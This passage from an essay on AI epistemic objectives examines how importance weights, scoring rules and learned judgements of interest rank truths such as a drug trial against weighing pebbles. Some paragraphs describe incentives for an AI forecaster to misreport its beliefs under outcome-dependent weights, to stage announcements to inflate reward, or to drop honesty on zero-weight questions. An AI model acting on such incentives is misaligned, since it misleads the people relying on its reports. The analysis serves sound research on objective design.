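The quadratic score depends on how the designer divides the world into questions. If the only question about the pebbles is whether most of them weigh over 5 grams, weighing them scores about 0.25 instead of 2,500, still slightly more than the drug trial's 0.2025.

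Dividing up the drug question has the opposite effect. Suppose each patient who takes the drug has a 60% chance of recovery if it works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Before the trial, the AI forecasts a 50% chance of recovery for every patient. Afterwards it forecasts 59% or 41%, which lowers its expected penalty by 0.0081 per patient. If the list has a separate question for each of a million future patients, the trial lowers the total expected penalty by 8,100 and ranks first, though only the list of questions has changed.

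Treanor argues that counting truths is the wrong way to measure knowledge, however carefully the list is drawn up. The problem of infinity that he finds in counting truths also arises in counting the errors a person has avoided. A person with 8 false beliefs and a person with 408 have avoided equally many falsehoods, because both have avoided infinitely many.

Readers may suspect a trick with infinite sets, so Treanor also argues from ordinary sentences, some of which convey more about the world than others. Counting the simple truths in them seems promising only for a few words, such as "bachelor". Nobody knows how many simple truths are in the statement that the cell is the basic unit of all known living organisms, and there may be no definite number.

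Information theory instead measures a statement by how improbable it was, in bits. This accounts for the unequal sizes of truths, but the number of bits depends on the agent's hypotheses and prior, so the measure still requires the choices described above.

A designer could also reply that an AI needs only a finite list of worthwhile questions. Treanor considers this a different goal from seeking truth, just as being kind to one's compatriots differs from being kind to everyone. An engineer may not mind, since the aim is to build a useful AI, not to define the love of truth. But Treanor adds that restricted goals have similar problems. In the example of the million patients, the list is finite, yet the way it is divided still determines the ranking.

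Treanor supports his alternative, measuring resemblance to the world, by analogy with similarity between ordinary objects. Any two objects share infinitely many properties, so counting shared properties can't measure how similar they are. Two oranges share the properties of being citrus fruits and of not being Jupiter, but the first makes them far more alike. Similarly, learning that an object is a citrus fruit brings someone much closer to knowing what it is than learning that it isn't Jupiter.

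Treanor counts resemblance as a measure of truth in a broad sense, faithfulness to an original. He thinks this is closer to what people mean by getting the world right than the narrower sense in which only statements and beliefs can be true or false. He also argues that gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones become parts of a single aim, rather than two aims to balance, because true beliefs bring the picture closer to the world and false ones move it further away. A designer who could measure resemblance would therefore not need to choose a separate penalty for errors, the c in the example of the widget inspectors.

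But Treanor's measure can't be calculated without a theory of similarity, a gap like the missing standard for a natural machine. It is also unclear where his measure would rank the drug. If a picture of Chimborazo that is wrong by a millimetre is almost perfect, a picture of the Earth that is wrong only about what one drug does to one disease might be too. He could reply that a drug's effects are part of what kind of thing it is, and so count for more than the weights of pebbles. Even then, a drug that cures a fatal disease might count no more than a mineral that turns pebbles green.

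## How importance weights change the objective

If no neutral measure ranks the drug trial first, a designer can give the question about the drug more weight. Looks proposed weights of this kind for compression progress. His version rewards an agent for compressing the contents of books or pictures of human faces, but not for compressing the output of a pseudorandom generator. He thought people's curiosity works like this, most obviously in their interest in faces and one another's relationships. In his view, even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they are grounded in bodily experience. He called the weighted principle less elegant than Schmidhuber's but perhaps more practical.

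The other measures have weighted forms too:

weighted compression progress = Σ w(d) × bits saved on d, summed over the kinds of data d in the agent's history

weighted information gain = Σ w(q) × fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about q, summed over the questions

weighted score = Σ w(q) × fall in the penalty on q, summed over the questions.

Weights on compression can only remove or rescale existing rewards. A weight of zero for generator output cancels the 999,872 bits that the AI earned by obtaining the seed. But the drug trial saved no bits, so no weight can reward it unless its result helps to shorten some other record. Weights on data also don't separate important regularities from trivial ones. An agent rewarded for compressing books is rewarded for every regularity in them, including the publisher's hyphenation rules.

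We ​ighting questions can give the drug trial higher priority, because the trial does reduce uncertainty. However, the agent must then calculate its information gain separately for each question, and it is rewarded more than once for the same discovery when questions overlap. If the list includes both "Does the drug work?" and "Would a larger trial show that the drug works?", the agent gets credit on both questions for one trial.

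### The weight the drug trial needs

In the comparison of four discoveries, weighing 10,000 pebbles yielded 10,000 bits of information gain and the drug trial yielded 0.71. If each pebble question has a weight of 1, the drug question needs a weight of about 14,000 for the trial to score higher than the pebbles. Under the quadratic score, the gains were 2,500 and 0.2025, so a weight of about 12,300 is enough. The required weight is lower because the quadratic score gives more credit for partial knowledge. An agent that moves from 50% to 95% confidence can expect 81% of the credit for certainty under the quadratic score and 71% under information gain.

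Most people would probably agree that a possible cure matters more than 14,000 times as much as the weight of a pebble. But the number of pebbles was arbitrary, and the importance weight the drug question needs is proportional to it. For N pebbles, that weight is about 1.4 × N under information gain and 1.23 × N under the quadratic score.

In practice, N is the number of pebbles the AI could weigh instead of running the trial. Suppose the trial takes three years and a machine weighs one pebble per second. Then N is about 95 million, and the drug question needs a weight of about 133 million. With ten machines, it needs 1.3 billion. Faster machines don't shorten the trial much if doctors have to wait to see how patients do, so a weight that works for one AI may fail for a more capable one. If the supply of pebbles is unlimited and the AI has unlimited time, no finite weight is enough.

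### Limiting the total weight of trivia

Philosophers who value beliefs by their accuracy have run into the same problem. In *Repugnant Accuracy*, Talbot compares near-certainty about all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with faint hunches about whether there is a particle at each of a vast number of arbitrary points in space and time. If every accurate belief has some value and the values add up, enough hunches are worth more than all human wisdom. The argument adapts Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better.

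Surprisingly few hunches are worth as much as one truth known for certain. Suppose a hunch is a credence of 50.1% in something true. It lowers the Brier penalty from 0.25 to about 0.249, so it takes about 250 hunches to match the certain truth. Giving that truth a million times the weight of each hunch only raises the number to about 250 million.

Talbot considers and rejects several ways to avoid this conclusion while still giving trivia ordinary positive value. If the value of a set of beliefs is their average accuracy, someone who knows a single truth for certain does as well as someone who knows everything. If each belief counts for less as the number of beliefs grows, adding many fairly accurate beliefs can be worse than adding a few false ones. He concludes that accurate beliefs about boring subjects must have either no value or infinitesimal value, so no number of them is worth as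 much as one interesting truth.

An AI with infinitesimal weights on trivia would treat questions about pebbles as a tie-breaker, considering them only when it could do nothing at all for an important question. The placement of the boundary between interesting and trivial questions therefore matters a lot, because a question just on the interesting side outweighs any number just on the other side. Talbot leaves open what makes a subject interesting, whether the boundary is sharp and whether practical usefulness affects it. He also accepts that the problem may return among interesting questions, because if there are enough of them, faint hunches about them all could outweigh deep knowledge of a few. He finds this more tolerable, since the hunches are at least about something worthwhile.

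A designer can also keep finite weights but limit their total. Suppose the drug question has a weight of 1,000 and all the questions about pebbles have a combined weight of 100. The AI then earns about 710 from the trial and at most 100 from the pebbles, however many there are. For example, the first pebble could have a weight of 50, the next 25, the next 12.5 and so on. Each question keeps its weight whatever else the AI knows, which avoids Talbot's objection to diminishing value. However, identical pebbles get very different weights for no good reason.

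The limit has to apply to the total weight of all trivia. If pebbles, sand grains, leaves and five other kinds of object each have a combined weight of 100, together they can outweigh the trial, and an AI could easily find more kinds. Giving every unlisted question a weight of zero solves this, but it also gives zero weight to important questions that nobody has thought of. For example, a list written in 1970 would not have included questions about a hole in the ozone layer.

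Giving a question zero weight also removes an AI's reason to be accurate, honest or even consistent about it, because the AI gets the same score whatever it reports. Similarly, Talbot proves that if a person's boring beliefs have no value or almost none, the standard argument from accuracy no longer shows that all of that person's beliefs should obey the laws of probability.

### Weights and honest forecasts

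Weighting questions by importance doesn't have to make forecasts less honest. A fixed positive weight multiplies a forecaster's whole expected penalty, so her true belief is still her best report. A larger weight gives her more reason to research the question without rewarding her for misreporting what she finds. The quadratic score therefore stays proper when each proposition has its own fixed weight, as Levinstein (2018) points out in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*.

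It stops being proper if the weight depends on what happens. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of a disaster, and the designer multiplies her penalty by nine if the disaster happens, because that is when the forecast matters most. If she reports a probability of p, her expected penalty becomes

0.1 × 9 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p² = 0.9 × [(1 − p)² + p²],

which is lowest at p = 50%.

| Reported chance of disaster | Expected penalty, equal weights | Expected penalty, disaster weighted nine times |
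|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of a disaster is *q*, and the weight for a disaster is *a* times the weight for no disaster. Her best report is then *aq* / (*aq* + 1 − *q*). If *q* is 10% and *a* is 99, she should report 92%. A designer who knows *a* can calculate her real belief from her report, but anyone who takes the forecast at face value will be badly misled.

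Multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. The forecaster then does best by reporting her real probabilities multiplied by the weights and rescaled to add up to 1. This general result comes from research on weather and economic forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) found it in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, where they looked for a way to emphasise part of a variable's range without giving forecasters a reason to hedge. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) also sets it out.

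In the extreme case, where people judge forecasts only after a disaster, the best strategy is always to predict one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. One of their examples is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in 2012 after a trial over their failure to warn the public, and Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A trial like that gives other scientists a strong reason to raise the alarm whatever they believe.

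Lerch and colleagues also simulated 10,000 observations that were only partly predictable and had a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster made the best possible forecasts, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of them. Over all the cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. But on the highest 5% of observations, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. This advantage disappeared when the ideal forecaster could predict most of the variation.

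An evaluator can reward alarmism by accident. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone predicted such high demand. If the shop reviews only days like this, sound forecasts will seem too low. A designer who tested an AI's foresight only on pandemics and financial crashes that actually happened would make the same mistake.

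Gneiting and Ranjan's remedy is to attach weights to thresholds. A forecast of a river's height implies a probability for each question of the form "Will the river stay at or below z metres?" Their score takes the Brier penalty for every such question, multiplies it by a weight w(z) and adds up the results:

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the river stays at or below z, y is its actual height, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it did stay at or below z and 0 otherwise. A designer can give flood levels nine times the weight of ordinary levels. The questions about floods then count heavily on dry days as well as wet ones, so false alarms cost as much as they should. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, a score of this kind that looked only at the top 5% of the range put the ideal forecaster back in front, with a penalty of 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist.

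If w(z) is zero below the flood level, two forecasts that differ only there get the same score. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) therefore trains models on the ordinary score plus a multiple of the weighted one, so that every level keeps some weight. This works for a river because its height has a limited range. Giving every possible question some weight would bring back the problem of unlimited questions about pebbles, unless the designer also limited the total weight.

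Weights can also throw away useful evidence. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could distinguish a correct forecast from an incorrect one. The ordinary logarithmic score identified the correct forecast much more often than weighted scores that counted only rare, extreme values. A forecaster who has the whole distribution right also does better on ordinary days, so a score that ignores those days loses most of the evidence. Importance weights matter more when nobody has everything right and an agent has to choose where to be accurate.

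### When importance depends on other facts

A related problem, more awkward than the disaster example, is that the importance of one question often depends on the answer to another. Levinstein gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who almost lost his second bid for the US Senate. Robert Caro's biography of Johnson runs to thousands of pages, and Levinstein thinks that much detail would not be worth knowing if Johnson had lost and his political career had ended. Similarly, someone who wants to understand the greatest threat to humanity should care about machine learning in one possible world and crop yields in another.

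Suppose an AI forecasts whether a city's hospitals will run out of beds, and the designer gives the question ten times the weight if there is a pandemic. The AI thinks there is a 10% chance of a pandemic. It expects a shortage with 90% probability if there is one and with 10% probability otherwise, so its overall credence in a shortage is 18%. Its best report is

(10 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (10 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 52%.

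Here the designer can't recover the AI's real belief from its report and the weights alone, because the distortion also depends on what the AI thinks about pandemics. Levinstein proves that no score can both be proper and let a proposition's weight depend on other facts in this way, if the score adds up separate penalties for each belief, changes smoothly and always rewards moving closer to the truth. He takes this as an objection to the philosophical project of deriving the rules of rational belief from accuracy.

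This problem is less serious for a designer, who can ask the AI how likely a shortage is if there is a pandemic and how likely it is if there isn't. The designer gives the first question a weight of 10 and the second a weight of 1, and scores only the answer whose condition comes true. The AI's best answers are then its real beliefs, 90% and 10%. Levinstein's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a conditional belief depends on two ordinary beliefs together. But the designer has to know in advance which conditions affect a question's importance.

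### Where weights could come from

The simplest source of weights is a fixed list. Looks suggested that the designer set the weights before the agent sees any data. This keeps forecasts honest because nothing the agent learns can change the weights. But the list is limited by the designer's foresight, and a more capable AI will probably discover more that the designer didn't anticipate.

Weighting truths by their role in explanations still depends on someone's preferences. In Levinstein's example, accurate beliefs about the speed of light matter more in a world where it plays a fundamental part in the laws of nature than in one where it plays none. A designer could give a question more weight the more other questions its answer helps to explain. But that would again reward knowing the positions of sand grains unless the designer also specified which facts are worth explaining. A fact's explanatory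 role also depends on what the world is like, and importance that varies in this way makes a score improper.

Value of information starts from decisions instead. It is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a question is answered before it is taken:

value of information = E[max over a of E(u(a) | e)] − max over a of E(u(a)),

where a is an available action, u(a) is how good its result would be, and e is the evidence that answers the question. The first term is the expected result of seeing the evidence and then choosing the best action. The second is the expected result of choosing now.

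Suppose a health service has to decide whether to adopt the new drug. If the drug works, adopting it will add 10,000 years of healthy life, and if it doesn't, its side effects will take away 10,000. At 50% confidence, the expected result is zero whether or not the service adopts the drug. The trial has an even chance of raising the service's confidence to 95%, in which case the service adopts the drug and expects to gain 9,000 years. Otherwise it rejects the drug and gains nothing. The trial is therefore worth 4,500 years of healthy life, and a perfectly reliable trial would be worth 5,000. Weighing the pebbles is worth nothing if no decision depends on them, however many there are.

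Learning a lot can also have no value if it doesn't change a decision. If adopting a useless drug would lose 300,000 years, the service should adopt the drug only if it is at least 97% confident that the drug works. The trial can never make it that confident, so the trial can't change the decision and has no value. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) gives a similar example with a cutoff of 50%. Moving from 49% to 90% is valuable because it changes the best action, while moving from 51% to 90% has no value because the best action was already the same at 51%.

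The formula applies to a particular person or institution, with a set of available actions and a utility function u that measures how good each result would be for them. A dying patient with no other treatment might take the drug even if she were only 5% confident that it works, in which case the trial wouldn't change her decision and would have no value for her. The answers to some questions would also be valuable to a poisoner. A designer who bases weights on value of information therefore has to choose whose decisions count and how to combine their interests.

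Anyone who uses a measure that seems to avoid this choice still makes it implicitly. Frankel and Kamenica prove that a measure of information matches the value of news in some decision problem exactly when it is never negative, is zero for news that changes no beliefs, and, on average, doesn't depend on the order in which news arrives. Both the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the quadratic measure meet these conditions. The quadratic measure matches the value of news to someone whose only payoff is her Brier score. Using it on 10,000 pebbles with equal weights amounts to assuming that somebody has the same stake in each one.

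The conditions also affect how an AI reports its findings. Suppose an AI's reward is the distance its audience's credence moves, a measure that fails the conditions. If the AI announces the result of the drug trial at once, credence moves from 50% to 95% or 5% and the reward is 0.45. If it first announces an interim result that moves credence to 80% or 20%, its expected total reward is 0.55. With squared distance, the expected reward is 0.2025 either way. Frankel and Kamenica prove that only measures matching a decision problem never give a reason to delay. A fixed positive weight preserves this property, since it only scales the stakes of the same decision.

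Health economists already use value of information to choose research. Fenwick, Steuten and Knies (2020), in *Value of information analysis for research decisions*, explain that when a health system has a fixed budget, bad decisions made under uncertainty harm people's health, so analysts can put a value on evidence that would improve those decisions. According to *Value of Information*, such work often measures utility as survival adjusted for quality of life. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* describes a pilot project to add value of information estimates to how American cancer researchers choose among proposed trials. These analysts have a defined group of patients, a short list of treatments and an agreed measure of benefit, all of which an AI choosing among all possible questions would lack.

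Value of information also changes with what the decision-maker already knows. A second trial is worth much less once the first has settled the question. A designer who wants fixed weights could instead use the value of a perfect answer, estimated in advance. That value is 5,000 for the drug question and zero for the pebbles. Under the quadratic score, the trial would receive 81% of 5,000, or 4,050, which is reasonably close to its true value of 4,500.

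Some knowledge is worth having even if nobody will act on it. Levinstein notes that Wikipedia has articles on medieval heresies, alchemy and quasars, which rarely help an ordinary reader make decisions, but would reject a well-documented history of somebody's front lawn. Conversely, knowing the result of a coin toss is worth a lot to someone who has bet on it, but almost nobody would call it important knowledge. To give quasars more weight than lawns, researchers could collect people's judgements of what is interesting and train a model to predict them.

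## What experiments show about learning human judgements of importance

Mathematics is a good place to test whether a model can learn which truths people care about. A computer can produce theorems without limit, but almost none would interest a mathematician. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) notes that rewarding an agent for every new state it reaches works well in a maze but not in mathematics, where only some new states are interesting. Mathematicians also leave records of the theorems they think deserve attention, so researchers can check a model's predictions against those records.

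### Theorems that mathematicians single out

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) ran a large test of this kind on about 237,000 theorems from Mathlib, the main library for the proof checker Lean. The test used three records of which theorems people single out. The first is the main results that contributors often list in a file's opening notes (3,205 theorems). The second is curators' lists of notable theorems, including a well-known list of 100. The third is theorems whose notes include a name for them, such as Fermat's little theorem (1,684 theorems). These records overlap very little.

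For each theorem, Gangloff measured 15 features that are available as soon as someone has proved it. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem, and how evenly the proof draws on different areas of mathematics. The model's estimate of interest is a weighted sum of these features:

interest = a₁ × f₁ + a₂ × f₂ + … + a₁₅ × f₁₅,

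where each f is the theorem's percentile on one feature within its own area of mathematics. Gangloff chose the numbers a so that theorems people had singled out tended to score higher than the rest, and tested them on files not used in the fitting. In an epistemic objective, the importance weight of a theorem would come from the whole sum.

Gangloff reports accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen theorem that people singled out above a randomly chosen one from the same area that they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

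| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use of the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

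The judge, a 2024 language model called Qwen2.5-32B, rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem, from 0 to 9, without seeing the theorem's name. When Gangloff also showed it the proof, it did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes that lead to the judge's knowledge of which results people teach and survey, which isn't visible in the theorem itself. Today's much stronger models might well do better.

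No single feature has an AUROC above 0.73, so none would be a good substitute for the whole sum. Later use is the weakest predictor in the table, and adding it to the 15 features changes almost nothing. One measure of use is how much proving a theorem once, rather than each time it is used, shortens the library. Rewarding an agent for shortening the library would therefore be a poor way to direct it toward the theorems mathematicians single out.

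Ranking theorems by surprisal, or how surprising their statements are to a general language model, does even worse. It puts a listed theorem above an unlisted one only about 30% of the time. This may be partly because famous theorems appear in the text that language models learn from. A theorem's score rises if it has a long proof for a short statement, builds on a deep chain of earlier results from several areas, or is novel compared with the rest of the library.

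An AUROC of 0.78 is less impressive given that main results make up only 1.4% of the theorems in the test. If the same accuracy held across the whole library, a typical main result would have about 51,000 other theorems ranked above it. Some of these may be interesting theorems that no one marked, but an AI that worked down the list from the top would spend most of its time on unmarked theorems.

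### How far mathematicians agree

A designer who wants one set of importance weights needs to know how much people's interests differ. Gangloff therefore fitted one shared set of numbers to all three records, and compared it with the set that suited each record best. The comparison counts only accuracy above chance:

share kept = (AUROC with shared numbers − 0.5) / (AUROC with the record's own numbers − 0.5).

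For main results, this share is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. Taste doesn't seem to differ between areas such as algebra and probability. When Gangloff fitted separate numbers for each area, they predicted the choices in that area no better than numbers fitted to all areas together.

Individual tastes exist but are weak. Gangloff examined which results 500 prolific authors chose to state in the introductions to their papers. An author's departures from the average in one half of their papers correlated with those in the other half at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 between two different authors. Fitting numbers to each author raised the AUROC by only about 0.008.

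These findings show less agreement than the 99% figure suggests, because the comparison leaves out any difference in taste that the 15 features can't express. Gangloff also points out that the people behind the three records share an education and a culture, so they may have learned to value the same things.

### Other libraries and later choices

To test whether the agreement extends further, Gangloff applied the shared numbers to two other libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, which have their own communities and use different systems of logic. Only five features were available in all three libraries. The numbers from Mathlib predicted Metamath's list of 100 famous theorems almost as well as numbers fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). They predicted which HOL Light theorems are named after people better than numbers fitted to HOL Light did (0.749 against 0.715).

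They failed on Metamath's other named results, with an AUROC of 0.416, which is worse than guessing. Most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, under which numbers can be added or multiplied in either order. Such a law has a short proof that uses few other results, so it scores badly even though a lot of mathematics depends on it.

Importance is also harder to predict in ordinary research papers than in formal libraries. Gangloff tried to predict which results appeared in the introduction, using about 20,000 papers. Predictions from features of the statement scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, while those from features of the proof scored 0.63 and the judge scored 0.67. Informal proofs leave many of their dependencies unstated, and even the theorems left out of the introduction were interesting enough for someone to publish.

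The judge's training data might have revealed which results became well known, so Gangloff repeated the test on 1,418 papers posted after the judge's release. The judge did slightly better on these papers than on the older ones (0.70 against 0.67), which makes memorization an unlikely explanation for its performance. Gangloff thinks the recent papers were easier to judge because their source files were more complete.

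Predicting future choices worked well in one test and poorly in another. Using Mathlib's curated lists as they stood on four past dates, the model ranked the theorems not yet on them. The AUROC for theorems that curators later added was between 0.80 and 0.85, and the judge did better. But most of the additions were classics such as Roth's theorem, so the test mainly measured whether the model could anticipate curators adding theorems that were already considered important. In predicting which results later papers would cite, the features and the judge together reached only 0.60. A result's presence in its paper's introduction and its label as a theorem or a lemma predicted citation slightly better (0.63).

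### New concepts and near-copies

An AI that explores mathematics also has to invent concepts, and Gangloff's method does little to identify which ones are worth having. For definitions, the features available at the outset reach an AUROC of only 0.61, and the judge reaches 0.55. Later use is a better predictor, at 0.68, but it is unknown when a definition is new. Gangloff concludes that people value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible.

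Near-copies are a more serious problem for an agent that can generate truths without limit. A theorem about all triangles implies one about triangles with a side of length 7, another for length 8, and so on. Gangloff took 1,467 theorems that people had singled out and had a language model write dull variants of them, including special cases, weaker versions and routine generalisations. Only variants that a computer could prove were kept. The task was to pick the original from a group of candidates, typically six.

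The fitted model at first seemed good at choosing the original theorem, but it relied on the text that came before the theorem in its file, which the contributors had written to lead up to the original. Without that clue, it chose the original in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing and 34% for the judge. Even this small advantage over guessing came mostly from recognising how the language model wrote its variants. In a stricter test, Gangloff left one type of variant out of the fitting and removed features that could reveal how a variant had been made. The model then did little better than chance on weaker versions and generalisations, and preferred special cases to the originals 84% of the time.

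### Asking people directly

Lists and names are only indirect evidence of interest, since a theorem may be on a list because it is easy to teach. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) instead asked 63 online participants with some college mathematics to each rate ten school competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. They also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about harder problems, and put similar questions to 12 language models.

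Many of the models predicted the online participants' average ratings well. Mishra and colleagues measured this by R², the share of the variation in people's averages that a model's averages account for. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. When they split the participants into two random halves, one half's ratings accounted for 0.72 of the variation in the other's, so the best models predicted people about as well as other people did. The test used only 18 problems, and one of them was "What is 28 + 13?", which may have made agreement easier.

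The models did much worse at reproducing the range of opinion. Suppose half of a group rates a problem 20 and the other half rates it 80. A model that always answers 50 gets the average right but matches nobody's view. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, one set of ratings would have to move to match the other, which in this example is 30 points. The distance between two halves of the human sample was 9.5 points. Single models were between 12.4 and 21.9 points from the human ratings, with OpenAI's o3 the furthest away. Combining the answers of o3 and three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1 points. A designer could get a realistic spread from several models, but would still have to decide how to turn it into one importance weight.

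The models' reasons also differed from people's. The Olympiad competitors disagreed widely about the importance of, for example, a simple and elegant problem statement, while most models gave nearly the same answer every time, even over 50 attempts. The competitors' most common reasons for liking a problem included a solution that needs no sophisticated theorems, whereas Gangloff's scores rise with the depth of the results a proof relies on. The qualities that make a good puzzle evidently differ from those that make a notable theorem, so weights learned from one may not suit the other.

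Reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering, barely distinguished interest from difficulty. The R² between a model's ratings of the two was about 0.9 or higher, compared with an average of 0.47 for people. If a designer took importance weights from such a model, hard questions would tend to get large weights whether or not anyone cared about the answers.

Mishra and colleagues also had three models write new problems, removed the faulty ones, and asked another 30 people to rate the rest. People found many of these problems interesting. But the models that had agreed best with people about human-written problems were no better than the others at predicting ratings of the new ones, and the highest correlation for any model was 0.34. The study was a small pilot, but its result is worrying for an AI that makes up its own questions, because a model that judges human-written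 questions well may not be reliable on the AI's.

### Using a learned score to explore

Several systems already use scores of this kind to decide what an agent should work on. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) builds on agents that practise whichever tasks they are currently getting better at. Such agents can waste time on endless trivial variations, such as new ways of arranging silverware. *OMNI* therefore uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, and multiplies the chance of practising a boring task by 0.001.

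That factor is an importance weight. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a simplified version of the game Minecraft with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and about a thousand that were far too hard. If the agent is improving equally at all the interesting and boring tasks, the boring ones would take up 86% of its practice without the factor and 0.6% with it. With 15,000 boring tasks, though, they would take up half of its practice even with the factor. OMNI outperformed agents that chose tasks at random or only by their own progress. But Zhang and colleagues had decided beforehand which tasks counted as interesting, so the result shows that the language model's judgements agreed with theirs closely enough to help the agent learn.

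A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model invent the tasks too. Another check compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones to determine whether it is still interesting. This might help catch near-copies, which are easier to recognise next to the original. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that human interests are the best guide for a machine, but they accept that OMNI works in practice.

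Programs that invent mathematics need a way to measure how interesting an idea is. In the 1970s, one called AM used 243 hand-written rules of thumb. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) instead had a language model write short scoring programs. Each program guided an agent that built up number theory from a few definitions, and the language model kept improving the programs that led the agent to rediscover the most items from a list of 180 taken from a textbook. In one-minute runs starting from basic arithmetic, an agent acting at random found 4.4 of these items on average. Agents guided by the best hand-written measure, which favours concepts that take few steps to construct, found 8.6, and those guided by the best learned programs found 22 to 24.

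This is a large improvement, but the agent still missed more than 85% of the list. Some of the best programs also gave the concept of equality far too high a score, which filled the agent's theory with redundant statements. People's choices influenced the scores through the textbook, since the agent got no reward for a discovery that wasn't on the list, although Gangloff describes the scores as learned independently of what people select.

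### Evidence from other sciences

Outside mathematics, researchers have mostly used citations as the record of what people value. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained language models to pick the more cited paper in each pair. They counted an answer as correct only if the model picked that paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Their best model improved from 69.7% to 82.7% with training, and scored 83.1% on papers published after its training data ended. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6%.

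The model's learning carried over to other subjects and measures. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. The main version correctly predicted which of two papers had better peer-review scores in 88.5% of cases, and which had attracted more attention online in 86.3%. Training still helped when both papers were linked to the same researcher or were on similar topics, so the model hadn't only learned to recognise famous names and fashionable subjects.

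Experts' ratings of ideas that nobody has yet pursued may be harder to predict. Gangloff cites a 2024 study by Gu and Krenn in which GPT-4o predicted which research ideas experts would find interesting, with an AUROC of about 0.67.

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of their judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those it produced before training in 81.5% of cases. With an untrained judge, the figure was 73.0%, so what the judge had learned from citations accounts for only part of the gain. No human experts rated the ideas and nobody tried them out, so we don't know how good they were.

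In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) reject learned scores of interestingness because scientists often disagree about what is interesting. Their system looks for surprising results instead. A language model estimates how likely a hypothesis is to be true, tests it on a dataset and estimates again. The system earns a reward when the result moves the estimate from one side of 50% to the other. In a study of over 500 hypotheses, experts were surprised by 67% of the discoveries that the system counted as surprising.

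This suggests that a measure close to information gain can find things that are also new to people. But Agarwal and colleagues chose their 21 datasets, on subjects such as Alzheimer's disease, mortgages and fertility, partly because they were linked to leading publications. As with curiosity in video games, people had already made sure there was something worth finding where the agent looked.

### Interest and importance

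These experiments come closer than any of the neutral measures to ranking truths as people would, but they mostly predict what interests experts. Gangloff acknowledges that the data don't include applied mathematicians or scientists who use mathematics in their work, and their priorities could be very different. For example, an engineer may care about a theorem only because it helps in designing a safe bridge, whereas the mathematician G. H. Hardy valued mathematics for having no use.

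A truth can be much more or less important than it is interesting. A proof about infinite sets may fascinate specialists and change nothing for anyone else. Confirming that a cheap, familiar drug is safe during pregnancy may bore researchers and earn few citations, though millions of people would benefit from knowing it. Knowing which of two bottles holds the antidote could save a life, but that fact would never appear in a paper. Tong and colleagues' test on online attention includes attention from people who aren't researchers, but people also share papers because they are amusing or alarming.

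The studies also don't compare importance across subjects, which is the comparison an epistemic objective needs most. Gangloff ranks each theorem only against others in its own area, and Tong and colleagues compare only papers from the same field. Both had good reason, because proof lengths vary between areas and citation habits vary between fields. But a designer can't use the resulting scores to judge whether a result about malaria matters more than one about knots, and certainly not to compare the result of a drug trial with a fact about a pebble.

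Even a perfect ranking across all subjects wouldn't be enough to calculate the weighted sum V, which depends on how many times more one answer counts than another. A ranking that puts the drug question above a pebble question fits a ratio of two or a million. Gangloff's method recovers only the order of people's preferences, and Tong and colleagues' judge only picks the winner of each pair. To get ratios, a designer would have to ask people, including patients and engineers as well as researchers, how much of one kind of knowledge they would give up for another.

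## Whether weighting by human importance is value learning

A designer who asks people how much of one kind of knowledge they would give up for another is asking them what they want. Supporters of an epistemic objective hoped to avoid such questions, because answering them is value learning. The LessWrong post *maximal curiousity is not useful* argues directly that they can't avoid them.

### Ideas in place of outcomes

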